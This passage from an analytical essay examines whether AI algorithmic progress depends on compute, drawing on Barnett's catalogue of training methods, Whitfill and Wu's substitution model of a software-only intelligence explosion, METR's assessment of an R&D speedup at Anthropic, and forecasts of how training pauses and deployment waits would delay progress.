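Around that time, chips were gaining processor cores, but each core was no longer getting much faster. If Hanson is right that better hardware drives algorithmic progress, parallel algorithms (which divide their work among many processors) should have kept improving at the old rate, while serial ones slowed down.

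Nobody seems to have tested this systematically, and the evidence from the cases in earlier sections is mixed. Neural networks train on highly parallel graphics processors, and their methods have improved severalfold a year. SAT solvers, which mostly run on one core, improved more slowly after 2008 than before. But linear programming contradicts the prediction. When progress resumed around 2015 after a long pause, the gains came in the simplex method, which makes little use of extra cores. AI has also attracted far more money and people than solvers have, which could explain its faster progress without Hanson's mechanism.

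### Insight, scale and experiments

Some improvements need almost no computing to discover. Pomerance designed the quadratic sieve without numerical experiments, and the tenfold gain in CPLEX in 1998 came from theory that was up to thirty years old. This kind of progress could continue even if computers stopped getting faster, as long as people had ideas.

Hanson later added a second possibility to the post: researchers may already know of better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines, and adopt them as hardware improves. For example, the number field sieve is of little use for factoring 80-digit numbers, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with training compute. If computing stopped growing, ideas that need a larger scale would go unused.

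Hanson's original mechanism concerns the computing needed to find out which ideas work. Theory rarely predicts whether a change to a neural network will help, so researchers train networks with and without it. Chess programmers similarly have their programs play tens of thousands of games to confirm a small gain. With a fixed amount of computing, researchers could keep experimenting, but progress would slow if the remaining improvements were smaller and took more runs to detect.

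Hanson argued that if better hardware is the key to better algorithms, governments should subsidize hardware research before algorithm research, because the algorithms would follow anyway. He also thought this dependence on hardware would make self-improving software less likely to achieve huge gains.

### What 36 methods cost to develop

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for direct evidence on the cost of experiments. He listed 36 methods used in the main training run of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute for every model trained in that paper, and added up the results. Where possible, he also recorded the speed of the hardware, shown here as the equivalent number of H100 processors:

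| Method | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P (spreads training over many processors) | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known |
| FlashAttention (faster attention software) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
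| FP8-LM (training with 8-bit numbers) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not known |

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that the result is as good. Some, such as PTD-P, still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

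Among the other 27, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't account for the whole increase.

However, training compute for notable models grew faster, at about 4.1-fold a year. If both estimates are right, the experiments behind new methods have shrunk by almost 40% a year relative to the largest models.

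### How many would have survived a limit

Barnett then asked how many of these methods could have been developed under a limit on computing power. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, released in 2019, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, the hardware used in the NanoGPT speedrun. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

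Sorting the catalogue by date gives a less reassuring picture for anyone working under a fixed limit:

| Limit on FLOP per paper | All 36 methods | The 22 from before 2023 | The 14 from 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 10²² | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 21 | 8 |

A limit of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed about two-thirds of the older methods but only about a fifth of the newer ones. Barnett expects that if the trends continue, the median compute for methods that need training runs will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, with hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Limits at those levels might slow progress, although they would be only a hundredth to a tenth of what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

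The table shows how much computing researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. If their computing were limited, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or look for different kinds of methods. If only their hardware were limited, they could also wait longer for results. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about a year to perform 10²³ operations.

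Other gaps in the data make the compute figures too low. The papers mostly leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. One team in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, tried about two dozen other ideas on the way to a single record. If every method in the catalogue took 25 times the published compute, the number within a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would fall from 18 to 13. The drop is modest for such a large correction because the compute figures range over five orders of magnitude.

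The result for eight H100s is less certain because only 23 of the 36 entries list the hardware used. Of those 23, 13 fit within the limit. Of the other 13 entries, ten used more than 10²² FLOP, so researchers probably developed many of them on larger clusters.

Barnett also counts every method equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the efficiency gains up to 2023. The Transformer experiments were among the least compute-intensive in the catalogue, while the Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute. The count also doesn't measure how much limited compute would delay discoveries. A laboratory that could run only a tenth as many experiments might still find every method, but it would probably find them later.

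### Whether labor can replace computing

If researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by thinking harder about which experiments to run, then AI systems that do research could speed up progress even on fixed hardware. If they can't, experiments become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent the two possibilities with a standard formula from economics:

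research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labor, and γ is the weight given to compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The next table shows what happens to research effort when labor grows and compute stays fixed, assuming equal weights:

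| Increase in labor | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | none |
| 100-fold | 35-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold | none |
| 1,000-fold | 330-fold | 32-fold | just under 2-fold | none |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labor can break through.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee:

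ln(research compute / employees) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price ratio doubles, σ = 2.58 implies six times as much compute per employee, and σ = 0 implies no change.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list for each company add up to 25. They took employee numbers from a business database, the price of computing from rental rates for graphics processors, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. Because the companies don't publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

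The formula above gives σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like good substitutes. But researchers who build larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. That gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without more experiments.

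The results diverge because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year and the compute used by the largest models grows 4.1-fold, an experiment at their scale costs about three times as much each year. Companies bought more computing as its price fell, which suggests that it was replacing labor. But they also spent a growing share of their money on large experiments as those became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

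The second estimate is especially weak. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so one of the two inputs does not vary in the data. The regression can only detect whether the number of employees moved with prices after controlling for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

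The published experiments in Barnett's catalogue grew, but more slowly than the models. This suggests that the truth may lie between the first version, which assumes that larger models don't require larger experiments, and the second, which assumes that experiments must grow in proportion to the models.

### Why the answer matters for runaway progress

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a "software-only intelligence explosion" is possible, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve at this rate:

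rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall speed of progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain becomes harder to find as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Better algorithms also let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labor grows with A.

If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and colleagues found that this condition may hold, but the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling and progress explodes only if φ alone is above 1. If φ were that high, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

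Solvers and chess engines can provide evidence about φ and λ, because researchers have long records of their progress. They are a poor guide to σ in AI, because testing a SAT solver takes so little computing that a shortage of it rarely stops anyone from trying an idea. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ using only data from AI companies.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examines another way to estimate the returns to research. The key quantity is r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, progress explodes if r is above 1. But when the gains from better algorithms grow with training compute, companies that keep scaling up will measure more algorithmic progress than they would have made on fixed hardware.

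Davidson illustrates the size of this bias with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, a 3.3-fold gain. At the 2025 budget, the new methods do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. Using the smaller gain lowers the logarithmic growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter.

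Davidson calls the likely effect small, guessing that companies compare each model with a recent one. The bias would be much larger if they compared it with an algorithm from many years ago. A drop of a quarter could also change the conclusion if the first estimate of r were only slightly above 1.

### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

According to AP (2026), the main finding of METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was developing AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats this as a roughly twofold speedup from additional labor, most of it from AI. Davidson argues that this speedup rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later.

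A twofold speedup matters because, in the table of elasticities, even a thousandfold increase in labor would not quite double research effort with equal weights and σ = 0.5. But this ceiling depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be fivefold, and a doubling would be easy to explain even with a bottleneck.

Anthropic's computing resources were also growing, so this didn't test the effect of extra labor with compute held fixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on compute rose even faster. The assessment is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

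*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only 1.15-fold to 1.2-fold. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, and researchers also need compute for experiments.

### Small training runs and large research budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But these figures may not settle whether finding better methods takes more computing, because Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

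The two statements are compatible because a company uses compute for much more than its final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish training compute from experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, and from inference compute, which runs the AI systems that help them. A company can keep training compute constant while the other two grow.

Suppose a company has 10²⁶ FLOP a year for research and training, and this grows 2.6-fold annually. It uses 5 × 10²⁵ for its final training run every year and spends the rest on experiments, each at 1% of the scale of that run:

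| Year | Total FLOP | Final training run | Left for experiments | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 100 |
| 1 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 420 |
| 2 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | about 1,250 |

If the final run had grown along with total compute, the company could still have run only 100 experiments in year 2. Holding model size fixed therefore lets it run more experiments, which would ease the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version. An outsider who saw only the final runs would conclude that algorithms were improving without extra compute, although the company was using more than 12 times as much compute to find the improvements.

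Kaplan's figures are good evidence that capabilities can keep rising without ever-larger training runs, but they provide little evidence about whether algorithms would improve as fast if research compute stopped growing.

They are also limited as evidence about training because they cover only "most" models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest Claude models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, smaller models may have learned from them. The figure does include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, so Anthropic hasn't simply moved the compute to that stage.

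Better use of the training that follows the main run can raise a model's capability without a better main run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss after their main runs. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The main run has been improving too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The curve alone can't show whether better methods or more training compute caused the faster decline.

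Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to take over more of the work of improving algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he thinks this could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much, though he still describes compute as an important foundation for research.

### The cost of a six-week delay

Anthropic has also provided a case in which training pauses but research continues. In November 2026, it announced that it would postpone the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

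That is about 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can use the six weeks to find better methods for the postponed run. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training becomes about 1.23 times as efficient in six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days would then take about 73, recovering 17 of the 42 lost days for that model. The delay could affect later models even less, since it happens only once and research toward them continues.

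This is a forecast from a model, so it isn't independent evidence that research depends little on large training runs. If researchers had to test each method at full scale before making further progress, a six-week delay would slow them more.

The same group expects a larger effect from delaying the use of new models in research. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The wait slows progress more than the training delay does because it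 applies to every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland and colleagues see more promise in limiting the compute that companies use for AI research. Barnett's results suggest that such a limit would have to be very tight to stop researchers from developing most new methods, but a looser one could still slow them down by reducing the number of ideas they can test.
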